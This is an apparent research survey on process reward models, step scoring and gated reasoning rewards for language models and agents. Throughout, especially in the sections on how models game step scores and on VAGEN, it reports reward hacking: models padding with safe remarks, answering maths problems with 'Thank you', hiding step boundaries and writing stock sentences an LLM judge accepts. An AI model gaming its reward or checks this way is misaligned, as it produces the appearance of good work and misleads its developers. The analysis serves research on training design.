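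## Scoring the steps of a solution

A format check can't distinguish a sound derivation from filler in the right tags. A process reward model is meant to do so by scoring a solution one step at a time. Most research on these models concerns single-answer tasks such as mathematics and code, where a language model writes one response and a program checks the result. Step scores are good for picking the best of several finished solutions. They have a much worse record as a training reward, because the model being trained can learn to write steps that the scorer overrates.

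### From human labels to automatic ones

Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Feedback on answers was enough to get the answers right and needed fewer labels, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a reward model that approximated it. Since then, automatic checkers have come to score most answers, and models have largely replaced people as judges of steps.

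Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of mathematics solutions. A model trained on step labels picked out correct solutions better than one trained on final answers alone. Annotators usually look for the first significant error, which *AutoPRM* (2024) describes as a step that is wrong or that rules out a correct solution unless revised. Steps before the error count as correct and later ones as incorrect. This gives good labels but takes a lot of expert time.

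*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels steps without annotators. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of correct endings estimates how promising that step is. Trained with step-by-step rewards from a scorer that learned from these labels, Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH collection. Later methods search more efficiently. OmegaPRM, for example, looks for the first error by starting from the middle of a solution. If some continuations succeed, the error probably comes later, so it next tries a point further on, and it keeps halving the range.

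Rollout labels are noisy, since a model can recover from a wrong step or reach the right answer by luck. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, Math-Shepherd's scorer got 31.5 out of 100, while a scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels got 56.5. The two scorers started from different base models, so the labels don't explain the whole gap, but developers still use human labels. On the same test, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), step scorers typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and they did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

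### How a step score enters training

Developers first have to decide what counts as a step. Many split the text at line breaks, which is easy but means that the number of steps depends on where the model puts line breaks.

The scorer then reads the problem and the solution so far, and scores the latest step. A *discriminative* scorer produces a number from an extra output layer, while a *generative* one writes its judgement as text. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), a step's score is the probability that the scorer writes a marker meaning "no error", and the solution's score is the product of its steps' scores.

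The ranking of solutions can depend on how their step scores are combined. If every step scores 0.95, a ten-step solution has a product of 0.60 and a sum of 9.5, while a two-step solution has a product of 0.90 and a sum of 1.9. The product therefore favours short solutions and the sum favours long ones, while the minimum is 0.95 for both.

Reinforcement learning normally uses the sum. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, give the standard formulation, in which the score of each step arrives at its last token and training maximises

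$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right]$$

for a solution with $K$ steps, where $R_k$ is the score of step $k$. Without discounting, each token gets credit for every step score that comes after it.

### Correctness, progress and implicit rewards

A step can be correct without bringing the model closer to a solution. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts. It first restates the question, which leaves its chance of success at 0.5, and then finds the right substitution, which raises that chance to 0.875. Scoring by correctness gives both steps full marks. Scoring by *value*, as in Math-Shepherd, gives them 0.5 and 0.875, the chance of success after each step, so the restatement is still rewarded. Scoring by *progress* gives them 0 and 0.375, because it counts only the change in that chance.

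Setlur and colleagues' *Rewarding Progress* (2024) calls models that predict this change *process advantage verifiers*. The score of step $k$ is

$$A_k = V_\mu(s_k) - V_\mu(s_{k-1})$$

where $s_k$ is the solution up to step $k$ and $V_\mu(s)$ is the chance that a second model $\mu$, the prover, finishes correctly from there. The prover has to suit the model in training. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one from almost nowhere, so neither can distinguish good steps from bad. This is the same kind of step-level credit that Singh and colleagues estimated by brute force, at great cost in tokens. A trained verifier avoids running continuations at every update, but it can be wrong, and a model can learn to exploit its errors.

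*Implicit* process rewards need no step labels at all. In PRIME, which Cui and colleagues described in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), the reward model is itself a language model, and token $t$ of an answer earns

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token, $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until the sum of these rewards over an answer predicts whether the answer is correct. If the reward model gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the token's reward is $\beta \log 2$. The method in effect divides a score for the whole answer among its tokens. The method needs only outcome labels, so the developer can keep updating the reward model on fresh attempts,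 which makes the reward model harder to exploit.

However, nothing checks whether the split is right. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Correctness* that such models lack accurate process scores. The evidence that PRIME beats plain outcome reward is also weak. In one comparison on five mathematics benchmarks, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, and a model trained separately on outcomes alone averaged 48.3%.

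### How models game step scores

That comparison comes from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, who also catalogued the ways their own models gamed a step scorer. They blame much of the trouble on the sum. Suppose a scorer gives safe remarks such as "let's break the problem down" 0.9 each, the three steps of a real solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a wrong calculation −0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

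| Response | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The three-step solution | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Six safe remarks, then the three-step solution | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| Six safe remarks, then the wrong calculation | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| Six safe remarks and nothing else | 5.4 | 0.9 |

With the sum, every padded response scores higher than the plain solution, even the one that ends in a mistake. Averaging also rewards padding, since the six remarks raise the correct solution's average from 0.80 to 0.87. With the minimum, padding doesn't raise a correct solution's score or make up for a wrong step. However, a response made up entirely of safe remarks has no weak step, so it gets the highest minimum, as the last row shows.

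The two rules also distribute credit differently within a response. In the third row, the sum gives the first remark 4.9, because it gets credit for everything after it, and gives the wrong calculation −0.5. Training therefore encourages the remarks and discourages calculating. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen in their first kind of hacking, *only thinking, not solving*. A model asked to compute a trigonometric expression listed seven steps, such as using known identities and combining the results, but never put in a number.

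In the second kind, the model wrote its whole solution as *a single step*. The scorer treated a double line break as the end of a step. In one version of the training code, the baseline penalised responses with more steps, so the model stopped writing double line breaks. Computing the baseline over tokens solved this.

In the third kind, the model wrote no steps and answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A discriminative scorer judges each step from the text up to that point, so it can't detect that no solution will follow, and a polite remark contains no error for it to penalise.

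### What taking the minimum achieved

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the worst step of an $n$-step response, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

so every step up to the worst one shares its score, and later steps get nothing. In practice, the code multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight and then sums as usual:

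$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

With a small $T$, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score, but at the paper's setting of 0.1, the result is only roughly the minimum. The three-step solution in the table would score 0.74, and 0.80 with the six remarks in front, so a little of the incentive to pad remains.

They trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, from the best saved version of each model:

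| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus outcome reward on a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. When the minimum score was used instead, the models reached the same accuracy as outcome-only training in about 30% as many training steps. The combined reward did best on all three models, although it used correct answers for only 800 problems. On one model it averaged 53.3%, but nearly all of its lead over outcome reward there comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems. Without AMC23, the combined reward averages 46.0% and outcome reward 45.3%. On the other two models, the lead is still more than three points when AMC23 is excluded.

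Using the minimum only delayed hacking. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually hacked the scorer, usually by writing no steps, and Cheng and colleagues consider this inevitable with discriminative scorers. In the run they plot, hacking began at training step 270. Adding some outcome reward prevented it, because a reply such as "Thank you" never matches the correct answer.

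Even the combined reward failed when the weight on step scores was doubled. At step 361 the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the correct answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the outcome reward from repetitive responses hardly helped, because the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed.

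### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, and it cautioned that its failure didn't prove the approach unworkable.

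PURE's results support all three objections, especially the first. A model can hide its steps by leaving out line breaks, so the usual definition of a step is fragile. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), similarly concludes that process reward models often beat outcome models at choosing between solutions but have no clear advantage in reinforcement learning.

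Researchers have since found ways around each objection. Using a judge that reads the whole solution removes the need to define a step. Deliberately adding errors to solutions can provide labels without annotators. A gate can withhold the reward for reasoning when the final answer is wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step with a program derived from the declared types of its inputs and outputs, instead of a learned judge. These checks are reliable but catch only the errors that type declarations can express.

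DeepSeek returned to learned judges in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), where it trained a model to write proofs with a learned verifier as the reward. A proof has no final answer for a simple program to compare, so outcome reward wasn't an easy alternative. DeepSeek's objection to the extra computation still applies to problems with checkable answers. The gated experiments below used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show that a judge is worth its computation at R1's scale.

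### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, built the simplest gated design, which they first called Posterior-GRPO. A model writes reasoning and then a program, and earns

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}}=1]\,R_{\text{proc}}$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{proc}}$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. To train the scorer, a larger model wrote reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing link. The scorer learned which of two versions was better.

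Without the gate, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while coding performance stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one. With the strict gate, the model averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained with outcome and format rewards alone.

The scorer was surprisingly weak given the size of the gain. On 219 hand-checked pairs of reasoning traces, it picked the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This weakness is more worrying with GRPO, which can turn a trivial difference in reasoning scores into a large advantage when every program in a group passes.

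PROF, the method in *Beyond Correctness*, keeps the step scores out of the reward. It generates more attempts than it needs and uses the scores to choose which ones to train on. For attempt $i$ with $H_i$ steps, the ranking score is

$$c_i = \left[\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H_i} r_i^h - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}(H_i = 1 \text{ or } H_i \ge H_\lambda)\right] r_i^{o}$$

where $r_i^h$ is the score of step $h$, $r_i^o$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for solutions with one step or too many. PROF ranks correct and wrong attempts separately. Among the correct ones it keeps those with the best-looking steps. Among the wrong ones it keeps those with the worst-looking steps, or a random selection. It aims for equal numbers of each, so from six correct attempts and two wrong ones it would keep two and two.

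Ye and colleagues used a Claude model to judge reasoning and found that 26% of an untrained model's correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. Dropping the lower-ranked half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter is useful but far from precise, and about 18% of the answers it keeps would still rest on flawed reasoning. After training, the flawed share was 6% with PROF and 8% with ordinary GRPO, so most of the improvement in reasoning came with outcome training.

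Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, replaced the step scorer with a judge that reads the whole solution. Their judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, sees the problem, a reference solution and the model's response. It gives 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for minor issues and 0 for a fatal flaw. PAPO normalises these scores among the correct answers only, and adds the result to the usual outcome advantage:

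$$A_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{out}} - \mu^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}} + \mathbb{1}[r_i^{\text{out}} = 1]\,\frac{r_i^{\text{proc}} - \mu_C^{\text{proc}}}{\sigma_C^{\text{proc}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations, and $C$ is the set of correct answers in the group. (The second term is zero if there are fewer than two.) For a group of four, this might give:

| Answer | Judge's score | Outcome part | Reasoning part | Total |
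|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.28 |
| Correct | 1 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.28 |
| Correct | 0.5 | +0.58 | −1.41 | −0.84 |
| Wrong | none | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

The third attempt was correct, but training still makes it less likely. PAPO depends heavily on the judge because it doesn't treat reasoning as a tiebreaker.

The three methods report these accuracies:

| Method, model and test | Outcome reward | Reasoning score without a gate | Gated or filtered |
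|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, coding average | 54.9% | below the gated version | 58.5% |
| PROF, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics tests | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| PROF, Llama 3.2 3B, the same tests | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |
| PAPO, Qwen2.5-7B, OlympiadBench | 46.3% | 44.0%, then collapse to 2.4% | 51.3% |

The PROF rows show the better of its two variants. On Llama, the other variant, which ranks wrong attempts as well as correct ones, scored 22.7%, worse than outcome reward. The ungated column mixes two designs, since PROF's comparison added step scores to the outcome reward and PAPO's used the judge alone. Still, in all three rows that allow the comparison, ungated scores did worse than plain outcome reward and gated scores did better.

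### Why PAPO gains more than a simple gate

PAPO raised the average score across six benchmarks by 3.1 to 5.3 points over outcome reward alone, with gains on all five models tested. One reason is that outcome reward alone provides less training signal as more answers are correct. Late in training, 69% of the outcome-only model's attempts had an advantage of zero, mostly because every answer in the group was correct. With PAPO, the share was 44%.

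Multiplying the outcome reward by the judge's score is also a gate, but it reached only 46.7% on OlympiadBench. Tan and colleagues suggest that it leaves almost no signal when all answers are correct and their scores are similar, but in such a group the product equals the judge's score, and normalising it gives the same advantages as PAPO. So the difference must come from groups with both correct and wrong answers. In the example above, multiplication would put the third attempt 1.2 below the other correct ones, while PAPO puts it 2.1 below. ReCode also normalises a single combined reward and still gained 3.6 points on code, so separate normalisation isn't always necessary.

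Tan and colleagues tested whether just any extra signal would have helped. Random scores did worse than ordinary GRPO. Training that rewarded correct answers for their length reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. A larger judge with a finer rubric raised PAPO's result from 51.3% to 54.7%. These results are good evidence that the judge's scores carry real information. Three human annotators agreed with the judge on 94.6% of correct answers, though agreement is easy if most of those answers deserve full marks.

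A model can still game a judge that writes out its reasons. Without a gate, Tan and colleagues' judge gave credit to long wrong answers even when it had the reference solution, and the model being trained ended up producing memorised filler unrelated to the question. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in training a judge. The judge earned a process reward when its criticisms matched those of human reviewers, and it learned to repeat the same criticism while its outcome reward fell.

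One precaution is to evaluate with a different judge. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write web applications, penalises individual lines of code using a compiler, a style checker and a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge. For evaluation, a Claude Opus 4.6 judge compares only the finished pages, not the code. The two judges come from the same company and may share some preferences, but well-worded comments in the code can't affect the second judge's comparisons.

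### What a correct answer can hide

A gate that withholds the judge's score from wrong answers removes the reward for fluent reasoning that leads to them. Among correct answers, the ranking still depends entirely on the judge. Suppose a model can multiply 17 by 24 without writing anything down. If it added a derivation, a second method and a check, a judge that favours thoroughness would score the response higher, although the added text played no part in finding the answer. As the model improves, more groups of sampled responses contain only correct answers, so more of its training depends on such preferences.

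PAPO's results are consistent with this concern but don't confirm it. On problems that both models solved, 47.7% of the PAPO model's responses contained an explicit verification step, compared with 22.7% for the model trained only on outcomes. Given the PAPO model's higher accuracy, some of that checking must catch mistakes on other problems. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether the answer depends on the checking, so it is unclear how much of it makes no difference to the answer. Cutting the traces short, as Yu and colleagues did, would help to measure this.

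Ye and colleagues came closer to such a test. They took problems that both PROF and GRPO had solved, restarted from each step, and measured how often the continuation was correct. PROF's steps scored higher on all five benchmarks, by 9% to 37%. This suggests its intermediate steps were more useful, but a trace that reveals the answer early would also score well.

Rewarding reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model write more. On one coding benchmark, Fan and colleagues' model wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the outcome-only model and solved more problems. Their scorer was trained on pairs in which the improved version could be one with redundant steps removed, which may have led it to score concise reasoning higher.

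Most step scorers have not been trained to recognise redundant steps. PRMBench tests scorers on different kinds of error, and its "simplicity" category covers redundant and circular steps. PURE's scorer got 70.2 for soundness but only 52.2 for simplicity. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses labels that may help, because they distinguish a good step from one that is merely "OK", such as a correct restatement or a "Good job!". A developer could give no reward for "OK" steps, which would remove the incentive for obvious padding. A redundant check that looks like real work would still be hard to recognise from the text alone.

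## Scoring reasoning turn by turn in agents that act

An agent's reasoning can be easier to test than the steps of a mathematical solution, because every action produces a result. If a Sokoban agent writes that the box is to its right, a scorer can compare that claim with the position recorded in the game. Opening a page shows whether a search agent was right to expect a date there. The environment also marks where each turn ends, so an agent can't hide its steps by leaving out line breaks, as Cheng and colleagues' mathematics model did.

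Reasoning is in some ways harder to reward when the model also acts. The outcome arrives after many turns, and the agent largely decides how many turns to take, so a reward per turn encourages it to take more. The action also may not follow from the thought before it, and a reward that depends only on the written thought can't correct that. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch in three open vision-language models that had to gather evidence about a hidden answer. Before each action, the model listed the answers it still thought possible. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the list contained several answers, the untrained models committed to one 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task.

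### What a reward per tool call encourages

Suppose a search agent answers factual questions and can make up to ten searches. It is right half the time from memory. Two searches raise this to 80% if it reads the results, and further searches add nothing. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

The developer wants the agent to look things up and considers two bonuses. One pays 0.2 for every search. The other pays 0.2 once, if the answer is correct and the agent gets it wrong when the retrieved text is deleted from its history. These are the average rewards:

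| Behaviour | Outcome reward only | With 0.2 per search | With 0.2 if the answer depends on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Searches twice and uses the results | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Searches ten times and ignores the results | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Searches ten times and uses the results | 0.80 | 2.80 | 0.86 |

With a bonus per search, an agent that runs ten searches and ignores the results earns twice as much as one that runs two and uses them. Even a wrong answer after ten searches earns 2.0, compared with 1.4 for a correct answer after two. With the other bonus, neither ignoring the results nor running the eight unnecessary searches earns anything extra. The average bonus is only 0.06, because the agent needs the retrieved text to answer correctly on 30% of questions (assuming the text never misleads the agent about something it already knew).

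The dependence test requires at least one extra answer per attempt, and an agent can game it too. If the agent writes early that it will rely only on the search results, it will probably give no answer once they are removed. It then gets the bonus even on questions it could have answered from memory, and its average rises to 0.96. A developer who wants every answer to be based on a source might accept this.

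*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* argues that most process rewards reward steps that look like retrieval, reflection or verification, without estimating whether those steps contributed to success. Its method estimates each step's contribution through interventions such as deleting the step.

*LongRLVR* (2026) has a more direct solution for models that answer questions about long documents. It combines the reward for the answer with a checkable reward for picking out the right evidence, and on several models this worked better than the answer reward alone. The developer has to know in advance which passages matter, which is realistic for a prepared set of documents but much less so for the open web.

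### Labelled reasoning tied to events

Rewarding a kind of reasoning causes the same trouble as rewarding a tool call. If every turn labelled as reflection earns 0.2, the agent will reflect whether or not anything has gone wrong. *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has agents label their thoughts as planning, exploration or reflection, among others, but rewards actions that helped solve the task. Simple rules determine which actions qualify, so the method needs no judge, and training combines these rewards with the outcome reward. In tests on the text games ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest set of unseen tasks. It also took fewer redundant actions and recovered better from errors.

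A rule of this kind might reward an exploration label only if the action leads to a room the agent hasn't visited, and a reflection label only if the last action failed and the next one works. Reflecting at fixed intervals would then earn no reward in itself. Exploration rewards would also be limited, because the agent eventually runs out of new rooms.

The reflection rule has no such limit. An agent could try a locked door, reflect, open the unlocked door beside it and collect 0.2, then repeat this at another locked door. Deducting 0.2 for each failed action would cancel the gain, as a matching deduction did for the simulated bicycle. So tying a reward to a real event doesn't prevent exploitation if the agent can cause the event at will.

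### Checking descriptions and predictions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, rewarded the content of the reasoning itself. Their agents see pictures of the environment instead of text, so they can misread the scene before they plan anything. On each turn, the agent describes the current state, reasons about what to do, predicts the next state and acts. The simulator knows both states, so the training code can check the description and the prediction. The turn earns

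$$r_t^{\text{reason}} = \beta_s\, \mathbb{I}(\hat s_t, s_t) + \beta_w\, \mathbb{I}(\hat s_{t+1}, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the true states, $\hat s_t$ and $\hat s_{t+1}$ are the agent's versions of them, and $\mathbb{I}$ is a matching score between 0 and 1. Both weights are 0.5. The agent also receives a format reward and a task reward, typically 10 for success.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Sokoban, Frozen Lake, household navigation, robot manipulation and a drawing task:

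| What training required or rewarded | Sokoban | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Description and prediction, for format only | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| The same, with accuracy rewarded and credit assigned by turn | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Much of the average gain came from requiring a description and a prediction, before their accuracy was rewarded. The last row combines two changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added the accuracy reward, and they also computed an advantage for each turn and then spread it over the turn's tokens. Their training curves suggest that the accuracy reward alone helped consistently, while the new credit assignment gave larger but less reliable gains. The benefit also depends on the model. In Sokoban, the two changes together raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.63 to 0.92, but InternVL3-2B's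 only from 0.36 to 0.39.

This reward could encourage an agent to repeat safe turns, as Wang's prediction reward did. Perfect statements earn 1 per turn whatever the agent does, so without discounting, ten easily predicted turns would earn as much as solving the puzzle. VAGEN's agents evidently avoided this, since they completed more tasks.

The agents did game the accuracy reward in another way. The judge, a small language model called GPT-4.1 nano, compared the agent's sentences with the true state, and agents learned generic sentences that it accepted. Late in training, one Sokoban agent wrote that the player would move left and then push the box left to the target, although the target was directly above the box. The agent wrote the same sentence with "right" in place of "left" for another position where the target was also directly above the box. This gaming was most evident with turn-level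 credit, which made the agent better at maximising whatever the judge rewarded.

To fix this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the language model only to convert each statement into a list of positions and relations, and had a program compare that list with the truth. The program computes an F1 score, which is high only if the agent's statements are mostly true and cover most of the truth. Suppose three relations hold and the agent mentions only one of them, correctly. Its F1 score is 0.5 because it left out the other two, whereas a lenient judge might have given it full marks.

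In Sokoban, they also subtracted 0.1 when a sentence was among the agent's most frequent and scored below 0.7. The agent can therefore repeat a sentence without penalty as long as it stays accurate. But if F1 is the matching score, the half-right sentence above still earns $0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.15$, so the penalty reduces but doesn't remove the incentive to use stock phrases.

### Judges for tasks without a known state

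No simulator holds the true state of a web research task, so developers often use judge models instead. According to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the Atom-Searcher system has an untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model score each step, while Principle Process Reward uses a process reward model that applies a fixed set of principles. Fan, Feng and colleagues object that such scores are easy to exploit and don't tell the agent how to correct its reasoning.

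Their own judge reads the whole attempt without seeing the correct answer. It writes an analysis, a critique of specific flaws and a score between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{model}}$$

where $R_{\text{rule}}$ depends on whether the final answer is correct and $R_{\text{model}}$ is the judge's score. They also tried using the critiques in training. The agent reads the critique of its first attempt and tries again, and both attempts go into the same GRPO group. At test time the agent works alone. These are the results for an agent built on Qwen3-8B, on four tests of research and general problem-solving:

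| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | Humanity's Last Exam | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 34.0% | 43.5% | 6.8% | 32.0% |
| With the judge's score | 36.9% | 45.3% | 10.0% | 41.0% |
| With the score and critiques | 43.7% | 46.2% | 10.8% | 43.0% |

The score alone helped on all four tests, though some gains were small. The GAIA percentages correspond to 35, 38 and 45 correct answers out of 103. At GAIA's middle difficulty level, adding the score reduced correct answers from 19 to 16.

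The critiques brought a larger improvement on GAIA, perhaps because a critique can lead the model to try something it otherwise would not. The second attempts also give the model twice as many attempts per group to learn from, which may account for part of the gain.

This design doesn't gate the judge's score on a correct answer, because Fan, Feng and colleagues want an attempt that fails at the last step to get a higher reward than one that was wrong from the start. The factor of 0.3 keeps a wrong answer from outscoring a correct one. But GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor whenever every attempt in a group fails, which must happen often on training questions as hard as Humanity's Last Exam. Mathematics models learned to exploit ungated judges, but accuracy rose here, so any exploitation didn't outweigh the benefit.

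### Process first, answers later

Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, reversed the usual gate for agents that answer questions with search tools. Their agent earns nothing for its answer until it can operate its tools:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{process}} + R_{\text{format}} & \text{if } R_{\text{process}} < 1\\ R_{\text{process}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{a} & \text{if } R_{\text{process}} = 1 \end{cases}$$

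$R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if a program can parse every tool call and the final answer, 0 if it can parse the calls but not the answer, and −1 otherwise. $R_{\text{format}}$ adds 0.1 for correct tags. $R_a$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how many words and phrases the answer shares with the reference answer. The total is at most −0.9 if any call can't be parsed, and between 1 and 2.1 if the calls and answer all parse. This partial credit is meant to help early in training. Su and colleagues report that the staged reward consistently worked better than a plain right-or-wrong reward.

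Models exploited the word-overlap score on long answers, so another stage was added in which a judge checks that the answer is factually grounded. Word overlap counts only after the answer passes this check.

Because $R_{\text{process}}$ doesn't grow with the number of calls, the agent can't profit from unnecessary searches. But as written, the condition that every call must parse also holds for an agent that makes no calls. Suppose answering from memory is right 50% of the time, while searching is right 80% of the time but produces a broken call in 15% of attempts. Leaving out the format bonus, the memory agent averages $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. The searching agent averages

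$$0.85 \times (1 + 0.8) - 0.15 = 1.38$$

so the reward favours memory, even though the searching agent gives a correct, readable answer 68% of the time. A developer could avoid this by requiring at least one call on questions that need a search, or by making the penalty for a broken call smaller.

### Rewarding the plan and ignoring the answer

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, removed the answer from the reward altogether. At the messaging service WeChat, where they worked, most user questions have no reference answer to check against. They trained a planner that only decides which tools to call, and gave its findings to a separate, untrained model that writes the reply. A badly formatted plan earns −1, and any other plan earns

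$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i(\tau) + R_{\text{repeat}} + R_{\text{error}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of tool calls, and $\gamma_i(\tau)$ is 1 if a language model judges on its $i$-th reading that the calls are complete, meaning they gather enough information to answer the question. The other two terms penalize repeated and incorrect calls, which discourages the agent from calling tools just to look thorough.

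With Qwen3-8B, completeness rose to 82.7% on ordinary questions, compared with 69.6% for an agent trained on its final answers. That isn't strong evidence, because the planner was rewarded for completeness, even though a larger model from the same family did the final scoring. A more convincing result is that the planner's system got 51.6% right on 855 public questions with known answers, compared with 45.2% for the agent trained on answers.

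Li, Hu and Wang argue that completeness is easier to judge than correctness. On 925 attempts that people had labelled as correct or incorrect, the completeness check agreed with the labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a judge of the final answers. But the reported F1 score of 84.6% implies that at least 70% of the attempts were correct, so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with the labels at least 70% of the time. The completeness check may still be a better training signal than the answer judge, but these figures don't establish that it reliably recognises a bad plan.

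### When exploration narrows

An agent samples its action after writing its trace, so if the trace settles on a plan, the action usually follows from it. Ten attempts that word the same plan differently then produce ten similar actions, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. Training also makes the successful plan more likely, which narrows the next batch of attempts further. In VAGEN, the entropy of the agents' text fell steadily during training, with or without the accuracy reward. The agents described the scene in many ways early in training but later used short, fixed sentences.

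This matters most when the agent has to find out how its environment works. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning often struggle with such tasks and adapt poorly after trial and error. Its method optimises reward across several episodes, so a failed early episode can still be worthwhile for what the agent learns from it.

Telling an agent to explore isn't a reliable solution. *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) tested this on AndroidWorld, a set of smartphone tasks, with agents of three sizes trained by four methods. The instruction lowered the success rate in eight of the twelve cases. The agents explored even where they already knew what to do, and made poor use of what they found.

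Hua and colleagues instead reward exploration according to how useful it is likely to be. On each turn, their agent writes a note $e$ about what to find out next and a memory $m$ of what it has learned so far. A separately trained model $q$ estimates how well a given note and memory fit with eventual success from the current state $s_t$. The exploration reward is

$$R_{\text{explore}} = \max\big\{\, q(e_{t-1}, m_{t-1} \mid s_t),\ \ \gamma^2\, q(e_{t-1}, [m_{t-1}, s_{t+1}] \mid s_t) \,\big\}$$

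The first term is the value of acting on the information the agent already has. The second is the value of also observing the state $s_{t+1}$ that its action reveals, discounted by $\gamma^2$ because getting this information and then using it takes two steps.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so that $\gamma^2 = 0.81$, and the current memory scores 0.6 (the scores here are invented). If the new state would raise the score to 0.7, the discounted value is 0.57, so the reward stays at 0.6. If it would raise the score to 0.9, the discounted value is 0.73, so looking increases the reward. In the experiments, a discount factor too close to 1 led to excessive exploration and irrelevant information.

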